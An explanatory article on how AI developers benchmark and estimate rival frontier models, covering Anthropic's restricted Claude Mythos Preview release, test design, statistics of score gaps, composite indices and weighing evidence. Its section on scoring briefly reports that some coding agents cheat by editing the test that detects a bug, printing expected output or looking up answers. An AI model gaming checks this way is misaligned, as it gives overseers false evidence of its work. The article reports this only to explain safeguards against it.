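# Restricting access to a frontier AI model: what it hides from rival developers

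## What a release tells rivals, and what a restricted release leaves out

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Only a few companies build such models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google (Gemini), and each wants to know how far ahead of or behind the others it is. They learn much of this from one another's products, because once a company puts a model on sale, its competitors can buy access and run their own tests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic defended some testing of this kind in August 2025, after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over a breach of its terms. OpenAI said that testing other companies' systems was "industry standard", and Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, said that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

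A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred real software bugs to repair. A company learns more from running its own tests on a rival's model, called direct benchmarking, than from the scores the rival reports, because a score depends on the harness, the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts during a test. A tester usually needs only the API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model that stays on its developer's servers. Some developers go further and release open weights, the model's learned parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model.

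Developers also use their models themselves, often well before anyone outside can. This is called internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. Earlier authors mostly reserved it for models that only the developer can use. The broader definition suits questions of competition better, because a rival has reason to care what a model does for its developer whether or not it is also on sale.

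### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model had turned out to be unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing working attacks on them. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had models of similar strength. OpenAI had likewise withheld the full version of GPT-2 at first, in February 2019, as the trade publication R&D World recalled. Anthropic said that its only motive was safety, but *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that sceptics suspected a shortage of computing capacity.

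Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: three big cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), four companies best known for hardware (NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the open-source non-profit the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to roughly 50. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. For use beyond the credits, participants pay $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it returns (a token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word). They reach the model through Anthropic's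 API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic had by then been using the model internally for six weeks. Its *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal release to 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. A separate risk report from Anthropic describes heavy internal use for coding and data generation.

In a system card, a developer reports a model's test results, risks and safeguards. These cards normally accompany a product, but the 245-page card for Mythos Preview was the first that Anthropic had published for a model without general commercial release. Its main table compares Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own previous best model, and Mythos Preview is ahead on nearly every line. On the same day, Anthropic's security researchers published a long technical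 account of their search for flaws, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They summarize the prompt, explain how they divided the work among many copies of the model, and put the cost of a thousand runs against the OpenBSD operating system at under $20,000. They also explain, step by step, how several of the repaired flaws worked.

Anthropic also withheld a good deal. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues describe many of them only in outline. They instead print cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints that will let Anthropic show later that it already had a given document in April. They concede that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. The Schneier on Security essay *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* called the published results a "highlight reel" and noted that they omit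 how often the model reports flaws in sound code. The complaint is fair, because a model that finds a thousand real flaws in a thousand reports is more useful than one that produces fifty thousand reports to find the same number, and the April documents did not show which kind Anthropic had.

### Hearing of a capability, measuring it, copying it

A competitor might want to learn that a capability exists, to measure it, or to copy it. A developer can allow one of these without the others, though people tend to use the word "reveal" for all three.

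A rival can learn from one credible sentence that a line of work pays off, and the developer cannot take that sentence back. The rival can then move people and computers to that work with less fear of a dead end. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), an economic model of safety warnings that opens with the Mythos announcement, cites a case from mathematics. By OpenAI's own account, it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI had only the rumours to go on, with no model to test and no method to imitate.

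Measuring a model means finding out how strong it is, on which tasks, at what cost and where it fails, and this requires access. Anthropic's own system card gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI had reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4 with a specialised harness. Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 itself and got 68.3% under the standard limits, then 75.3% on a corrected version of the tasks with about four times as much time. It also tried Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could no longer reproduce that model's earlier best results and left it out of the extended comparison. Anthropic could run these checks because it had access to both models. A company without access to Mythos Preview could read Anthropic's figures for it but could not rerun the test with a different time limit.

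OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the announcement. The comparison table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* includes two models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Mythos Preview. The omission is only weak evidence that restricting a model keeps it out of rivals' tests. OpenAI could have reprinted Anthropic's published scores, as R&D World did when it compared the two models, and companies are reluctant to advertise a competitor's better results.

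Copying a capability means reproducing it in a model of one's own. A rival that has the weights already has the full capability. Without them, it can try distillation, which is training one model on a large number of another's outputs to copy its abilities. Limiting access to a short list of known partners makes it much harder to collect that many outputs. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, which on balance favours early release, acknowledges that public access lets other developers distil a model or use it for their own research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of early release. Anthropic clearly had distillation in mind when it released a Mythos-level model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain distillation requests to a weaker model instead of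 answering them.

A rival can also copy by learning the method. The system card reports that Anthropic's rate of progress, on an index that combines many benchmarks, rose in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. It attributes the gains that Anthropic could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. Anthropic does not describe the advance, because the details are "research-sensitive". A competitor who reads the passage learns that human researchers made an advance, but not what it was.

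Carlini and colleagues disclose a little more. They write that Anthropic never explicitly trained the model for its security skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This gives a rival already working on those three things a reason to continue, but it hardly explains how to make the improvements.

### What restricting access removes

In a restricted release, the developer decides both who may use the model and what to say about it. Restricting access prevents anyone shut out from benchmarking the model directly. The restriction removes the capability signal, meaning anything observable that changes a rival's estimate of what the developer's models can do, only if the developer also keeps quiet. Anthropic restricted access but spoke at length. Its announcement revealed that the capability existed and how large Anthropic estimated it to be, while the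 restriction limited independent measurement and copying. A developer that opens a model to every paying customer but publishes no scores conceals very little, because competitors can benchmark the model themselves.

"Anyone the developer shuts out" is a smaller group than it sounds. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all build AI models, and all four were launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview. The partner terms restrict use to cybersecurity, which presumably forbids a general benchmarking campaign, but a security team that works with a model every day will form a fair idea of its strength without one. The AI Security Institute, the British state body that tests advanced models, also had access and published some of its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A handful of people in a private online forum had unauthorized access from the day of the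 announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). OpenAI is the clearest example of a direct competitor that is not among the named partners.

A developer can only partly control whether its work stays secret. The six weeks of internal use before 7 April came closest to real concealment, but Axios' launch-day story, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, mentions that Axios and others had already reported on the model's capabilities. Rivals can also learn from disclosures that contain no test scores. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. Ding points out that a developer might certify only that it has found a dangerous capability, without reporting performance figures.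 Competitors could still infer that the developer has moved ahead, since dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects.

How much a rival learns from an announcement depends on what it already had. On launch day Axios reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for its own small group of approved users. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected other companies to release comparable models within six to 18 months, and by June Anthropic expected many of them to do so within six to 12 months. If the Axios report was right, OpenAI could have learned only a little from the announcement about what was possible. Developers further behind may have learned more. Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

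### Who else is listening

A developer may announce a capability even though silence would hide it from rivals, because it needs several other audiences to know about it.

A developer has to tell customers about a model before it can charge them $125 per million tokens to use it. It also has to persuade investors. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), published three days after the announcement, described a company valued at around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public that year. Nolan thought that refusing to release its best product could benefit the company in the long run. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, the most common argument that labs would deploy even models able to automate AI research was that they depend on investors' money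 and on revenue. Some participants thought that labs inside large technology companies had more freedom to keep such models to themselves. The same pressures give developers a reason to publicize their models. By publishing scores and limiting access to a short list, a developer can impress investors without giving its rivals a model to test. Publicity probably also helps with recruiting, since a researcher choosing an employer has reason to care who is ahead.

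Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. OpenAI had just announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. This restriction, too, came with a claim about what the model could do.

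A developer can brief governments in private, as Anthropic did with the US Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency about Mythos Preview. Some private reporting is compulsory. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Charnock and colleagues explain. But a confidential briefing doesn't warn the many software maintainers outside Project Glasswing, who needed to know that such attacks might be coming. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had to talk publicly for the security industry's sake, but OpenAI could read anything Anthropic told those maintainers publicly on the day it was published.

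## How to benchmark a rival's model you can use

Comparing two models fairly is hard because seemingly minor choices, such as how long a model may think or who marks its answers, can change a score by more than the real difference between two leading models. A tester should make these choices before seeing any results, since afterwards it is tempting to keep whichever settings favour the company's own model.

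### Choosing the tasks

Public benchmarks are the obvious place to start because they are cheap and other people's scores are available for comparison. But developers train models on internet text, which includes public test questions, often with their answers. A model may then recall a solution instead of working it out, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flawed software. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model drops from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt tasks may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Still, someone who had seen only the first score would probably expect too much of the model on unfamiliar software.

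Private test sets reduce this risk. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it comes from tests with private questions or held-out answers. But to test a rival's model through an API, a developer has to send the questions to the rival's servers, and can keep only the answers private.

The most relevant tasks for testing a rival's model usually come from a company's own work or its customers', but testers disagree about which work matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks that they built with 14 specialised data partners. It covers fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it, whereas Claude Fable 5.2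 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and conclude that AI could not yet automate Epoch. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the trial with newer models. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two then at the top of its general capability index. Eleven tasks can be enough to learn that a model is not ready for a job, but far too few to rank two close competitors.

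The tasks also have to be hard enough. When the best models solve nearly all of them, the test is saturated and no longer separates those models. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much saturation reduces that test's precision in placing models on Epoch's capability scale. A score of 50% would fix a model's position to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4 points.

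Artificial Analysis dealt with saturation in CritPt v2, a benchmark of research-level physics, by removing 30 of its 70 questions, which seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. The remaining 40 separate the leaders better, but each question is now worth 2.5 points.

Some benchmarks are faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently reviewed, it verified one, graded three as flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. A tester should at least read the questions that every model fails, since those are more likely to have wrong answer keys.

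### Fixing the harness, the effort and the model

A harness can considerably improve a model's performance. The blogger Simon Willison describes one, called Provider Adapter, that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse what it has already worked out. With a plainer harness, the model may have to redo some of that reasoning on each request. noze contrasts OpenAI's score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, with 63% from outside measurement. When two runs of the same model differ that much, the harness is the first thing to check.

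A tester can run every model in the same neutral harness. Artificial Analysis does this for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, with a harness it calls minimal and model-agnostic, according to a post copied in The Code's newsletter archive. The alternative is to run each model in its maker's own coding tool, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's, which is closer to what customers use.

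Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from both the general index and Codex. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% in the general index and 56% in Codex, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 40% and 37%. The gap was 19 points in both. That is reassuring, but both models come from OpenAI, and a change of harness could easily help one company's models more than another's.

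In-house comparisons have a built-in bias against the rival model, because engineers may have spent months adjusting a harness to their own model and then run the rival with default settings. This makes the rival look weaker than it is, which is a more dangerous mistake than overrating it for a company trying to find out whether it has fallen behind. The remedy is to spend comparable effort on the rival's set-up, follow its developer's guidance, and try the developer's own harness as well.

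Most frontier models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On the index that Artificial Analysis launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. It led GPT-6 Astra, in second place, by one point. If a tester ran one model at its default effort and the other at its maximum, the difference between their scores would mostly reflect the settings.

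More effort does not always raise a model's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the testing firm Vals.ai ran Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at five effort levels. The score rose from 76.7% at the lowest level to 89.8% at the third, then fell to about 88% at the two most expensive. The drop may be chance, but it is a good reason to test each model at several levels, then compare their best scores or their scores at equal cost.

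Limits on tokens and steps belong in the same plan, since a tight limit makes a slow, thorough model fail tasks it would otherwise have finished. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows reasoning models the maximum output tokens their developers permit. It caps turns per task at 500 in a test of long office projects and at 50 in a test of business workflows.

The tester must also know which model is answering. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked some harmless test questions along with dangerous ones, or passed them to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged request sent through the API got no answer, and evaluators could retry it on Claude Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Artificial Analysis recorded such fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, so the choice could shift the result by up to about eight points. A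 competitor estimating what Anthropic can build should set the flagged tasks aside and report how many there were, while a customer deciding what to buy wants the score with refusals and fallbacks included.

Public leaderboards carry a related risk, because the model entered may differ from the one released. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick specially tuned for conversation on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. It ranked second, far above the version Meta released to the public. A tester with access can avoid this problem by running the released version and recording its exact name and the date.

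### Repeating the runs and scoring them

Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. Averaging the results of repeated runs reduces the effect of this randomness. Artificial Analysis runs most of its smaller test sets three or five times and its largest ones once. It usually reports the share of individual attempts that succeed, called pass@1.

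Some published scores count a task as solved if any of several attempts works. Willison cites a score of 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra on a reverse-engineering benchmark, with up to four attempts per task. A model with an even chance of solving each task on each attempt would score 50% with one attempt per task and 94% with four.

Software should check the answers wherever it can. Testers now generally use other AI models to grade reports and presentations, which need a reader. A model acting as judge may prefer answers from models in its own family, so Artificial Analysis uses three judges for its test of office projects, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and always assigns a given pass-or-fail check to the same judge.

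Scores also depend on how strictly a test is marked. GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, it would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. The best score in October, 33%, is therefore much better than it sounds.

Some models cheat on benchmarks. A coding agent that cannot repair a bug may edit the test that detects it, or write a program that only prints the expected output. An agent with internet access may look up the solution. Artificial Analysis runs its office-project and physics tests in offline sandboxes, which prevents this. In its business-workflow test, a model that breaks any rule gets zero for that task. Automatic checks miss some cheating, so someone should also read a sample of the successful runs,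 starting with tasks that only one of the two models solved.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two models each attempt the same 500 tasks once. The first solves 400 (80%) and the second solves 420 (84%). The tester wants to know whether this 4-point lead could be luck.

With only the totals, the usual method treats the two results as unrelated samples. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

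√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 500) ≈ 0.0243, or 2.43 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.8 points. The plausible range for the true gap, −0.8 to 8.8 points, includes zero, so the second model may be no better than the first.

But the results are not unrelated. Both models took the same tasks, and tasks that are easy for one tend to be easy for the other. With per-task results, the tester can fill in this table:

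| | Second model succeeds | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First model succeeds** | 370 | 30 |
| **First model fails** | 50 | 50 |

The models did equally well on 420 of the tasks, which therefore contribute nothing to the gap. Each task scores +1 if only the second model solved it, −1 if only the first did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 20/500, the same 4 points as before, but the variance is now (50 + 30)/500 − 0.04² = 0.1584, and the standard error is √(0.1584/500) ≈ 0.0178. The margin falls to about 3.5 points, and the range becomes 0.5 to 7.5, which excludes zero.

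If the models were equally good, which one did better on each of the 80 tasks where they differed would be like a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would then happen only about 3% of the time.

The same totals can come from very different results on individual problems. If the second model had solved everything the first did, plus 20 more, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points. If the two had overlapped as little as possible, it would be about 5.2 points. A company can measure the overlap if it has access to both models, but not if it has only complete results for its own model and the rival's published total of 84%.

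Measuring a small gap between two models takes many tasks. With the same rate of disagreement, it would take about 1,500 to reduce the margin of error to 2 points. A model that scores 60% on 40 questions, tried once each, has a margin of about 15 points on that score alone. Repeated attempts narrow this somewhat but don't broaden the set of questions.

These margins don't account for contamination or a badly chosen harness. A tester who compares two equally capable models on 20 benchmarks should also expect one "significant" difference by chance.

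### Comparing cost and speed

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in cost and token use. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, mainly because Astra used about a third as many output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis.

List prices are a poor guide to such differences. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task, and describes it as particularly expensive for a model at its price. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models.

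Time per task is worth recording in a separate column, and some developers now report it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

For a competitor, a model's price and response time matter almost as much as its accuracy, because a company can run more copies of an efficient model on the same computers. But they are only indirect evidence of the rival's own costs. The rival may sell at a loss, and response times depend on how busy its servers are.

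### Composite indices

Running a dozen benchmarks gives a tester a dozen rankings. Composite indices combine the results into one number, and the two best known do this in quite different ways.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself. The firm converts each result to a common scale and gives each of four categories a quarter of the total weight.

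| Category (25% each) | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, business workflows (5%); GDP.pdf, professional documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics questions (10%) |
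| General | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge and not guessing (15%); HLE-Diamond, difficult reasoning and knowledge questions (10%) |

*AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) breaks down Mistral Large 4's score by category. The model gets 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, which average to its total of 26. The total alone doesn't show that the model scores about three times as high in knowledge work as in science.

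Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the scores on 17 November 2026 as 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, about 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

These scores are comparable only within one version of the index. On 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had then measured. After the firm swapped in harder tests, the same model scored 53, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now shows 50. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra first behind Fable 5.1, then tied with it, then seven points ahead on the October version. Anyone quoting an index score should give its version and date, and be suspicious of charts that join scores from different versions.

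The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does not require every model to take the same tests. It borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which can compare pupils who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

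A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises from there. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while one at 140 should get 39% and 25%.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the scores it has collected. It reports each capability with a 90% interval, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

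Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart had Fable 5.1 at 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. An old model's score can change because Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive.

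A two-point lead corresponds to about four percentage points on WeirdML and about ten on a steeper benchmark like ARC-AGI, for models whose ability is near the benchmark's difficulty. An overall lead can also hide a deficit in one area. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. The software engineering comparison is more relevant to a company that sells coding tools.

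The two indices have different weaknesses. Artificial Analysis controls the conditions of every test, but weights benchmarks by its own judgement of what matters. Epoch AI estimates from the data how informative each benchmark is, but some of its scores come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones. It counters this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It also acknowledges that developers can train specifically for popular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, Epoch AI's index makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

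### The dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude

All of this testing depends on the rival's permission. OpenAI lost at least part of that permission in August 2025, in the dispute mentioned earlier.

OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools through the API. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI systematically compared Claude with its own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. The results helped OpenAI see how its own models behaved under similar conditions and adjust them as needed, according to the WIRED passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

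Anthropic announced on 1 August that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, shortly before OpenAI was due to release GPT-5. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch, in direct violation of the terms of service. TechRepublic quotes the terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train competing models without approval or reverse engineer the service.

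Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, made the "industry standard" defence. She added that OpenAI respected the decision but found it disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

Wong and Nulty were mostly talking about different activities. Wong defended evaluation, which Anthropic said it would continue to allow. Nulty objected to engineers using Claude Code while building a competitor. TechRepublic understood OpenAI to mean that it had used the API only for benchmarking, not to work on its own code, but Wong did not claim this in the quoted statement. The public statements do not establish how much of each activity took place.

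Benchmarking is also hard to separate from building a competing product. A company benchmarks a rival's model partly to improve its own next model, so if a contract permits benchmarking but forbids building a competing product, the parties could dispute almost any serious comparison.

The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify for benchmarking access, though Nulty's promise to "continue to ensure OpenAI has API access" suggests it would.

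Anthropic had already withdrawn most of Windsurf's access to Claude in June, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing capacity, and added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

A company that benchmarks its rivals should save the full answers and per-task results from every run. If it later loses access to a rival's model, it can still run its own next model on the same tasks and compare the results, although only with the version of the rival's model that it last tested.

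## How to estimate a rival's model you cannot use

A company that cannot use a rival's model can still read what the developer, its partners and outside testers publish about it. Deciding how much weight to give each publication is hard, because a developer that has fallen behind has nearly as much reason to sound impressive as one that is ahead.

### How far a boast should move an estimate

Suppose a rival puts the chance that a certain developer is ahead at 30%, and the developer then boasts about a new model. Suppose developers who are ahead make such a boast 90% of the time, and others 40% of the time. In 1,000 situations like this, the developer would be ahead in 300 and boast in 270 of them. It would also boast in 280 of the 700 where it is not ahead. So 270 of the 550 boasts come from a developer that is ahead, and the rival should raise its estimate to 49%.

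If an independent test replaces the boast, and 90% of the developers who are ahead still pass but only 10% of the others do, there are 270 true passes and 70 false ones. The estimate then rises to 270/340, or 79%.

The test is more convincing only because a developer that is not ahead rarely passes it. A rival can do the same calculation using the odds that the developer is ahead, which start here at 3 to 7. The rival multiplies those odds by 90/40, or 2.25, if the evidence is the boast, and by 90/10, or 9, if it is the test.

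If the boast and the test are independent, the rival can multiply by both numbers, which brings its estimate to about 90%. But a news story that repeats the developer's own scores is not independent of them, so ten such stories should move the estimate no further than one would.

A developer's silence is also evidence: if leaders nearly always boast, as the same numbers assume, one that does not boast has only a 7% chance of being ahead. That estimate does not hold for a developer trying to hide a model, because it will stay silent even if it is ahead.

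Nobody knows these rates precisely, but a rival can often tell which of two pieces of evidence a struggling developer could produce more easily. That is enough to rank the evidence roughly.

### Ranking the evidence

The table begins with the evidence that is hardest to fake.

| Evidence | How a developer that is not ahead could produce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Results anyone can check, such as machine-checked proofs and confirmed software flaws | Hardly at all, though it could hide human help | Cost, failed attempts, other skills |
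| Published tests by government institutes and independent evaluators | By supplying a version that differs from the real product | Anything outside the testers' speciality |
| Partners' reports | By choosing friendly partners and paying for their use | How another model would have done on the same budget |
| The developer's own scores | By choosing the benchmarks, harness and settings | Whether the scores hold up elsewhere |
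| Prices and compute purchases | By setting a high price or spending heavily | What the money bought |
| Rumours | At almost no cost | Nearly everything |

Compute purchases rank low even though a data centre is difficult to fake, because developers that are behind buy computers too. The ranking also ignores how many skills each kind of evidence covers. A proof is much harder to fake than a table of benchmark scores, but it covers only one skill out of the dozen in the table. Regulators may hold better evidence in confidential reports that rivals do not see.

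### Proofs from unreleased models

In autumn 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced proofs of major mathematical results. On 26 October OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), based on an algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in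 my kitchen* (2026) that these proofs also came with Lean versions.

New mathematical proofs found by a model are among the strongest evidence of its ability that a developer can offer without giving anyone access. A mathematician can check a proof without using the model, and a company whose models cannot find such a proof cannot fake one.

Lean confirms only that the theorem follows, not Anthropic's statement that the model found its algorithm without human input. A Lean check also doesn't show how many attempts were made or what the computing cost. Developers don't usually publish a list of the famous problems on which their models made no progress. The same paper could therefore come from a model that solves one such problem in a thousand tries or from one that solves most of them.

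The startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). A rival can infer from this that the system needed at most three days, but not how many computers it used.

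Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since a model can try thousands of ideas and use a proof checker to reject the bad ones. Most office work has no such checker. A rival should therefore treat these proofs as evidence of the model's peak ability in mathematics, and look for other evidence of its cost, reliability and breadth.

The proofs also gave OpenAI and Anthropic evidence about each other's models. Two companies that publish the same result on the same day can each rule out being very far behind the other in mathematics. They can conclude little about which is slightly ahead, because each chose when to publish and may have learned where to look from a rumour of the other's success.

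### What Mythos Preview's published scores showed

Anthropic published far more numbers for Claude Mythos Preview. These are some of the scores it reported in April 2026, each next to the best score it listed from another company.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Best other company's model |
|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks, following links in a very large network | 80.0% | 21.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| SWE-bench Pro, difficult software repairs | 77.8% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
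| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions without tools | 56.8% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 82% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 79.6% | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| USAMO 2026, olympiad proofs | 97.6% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 94.5% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

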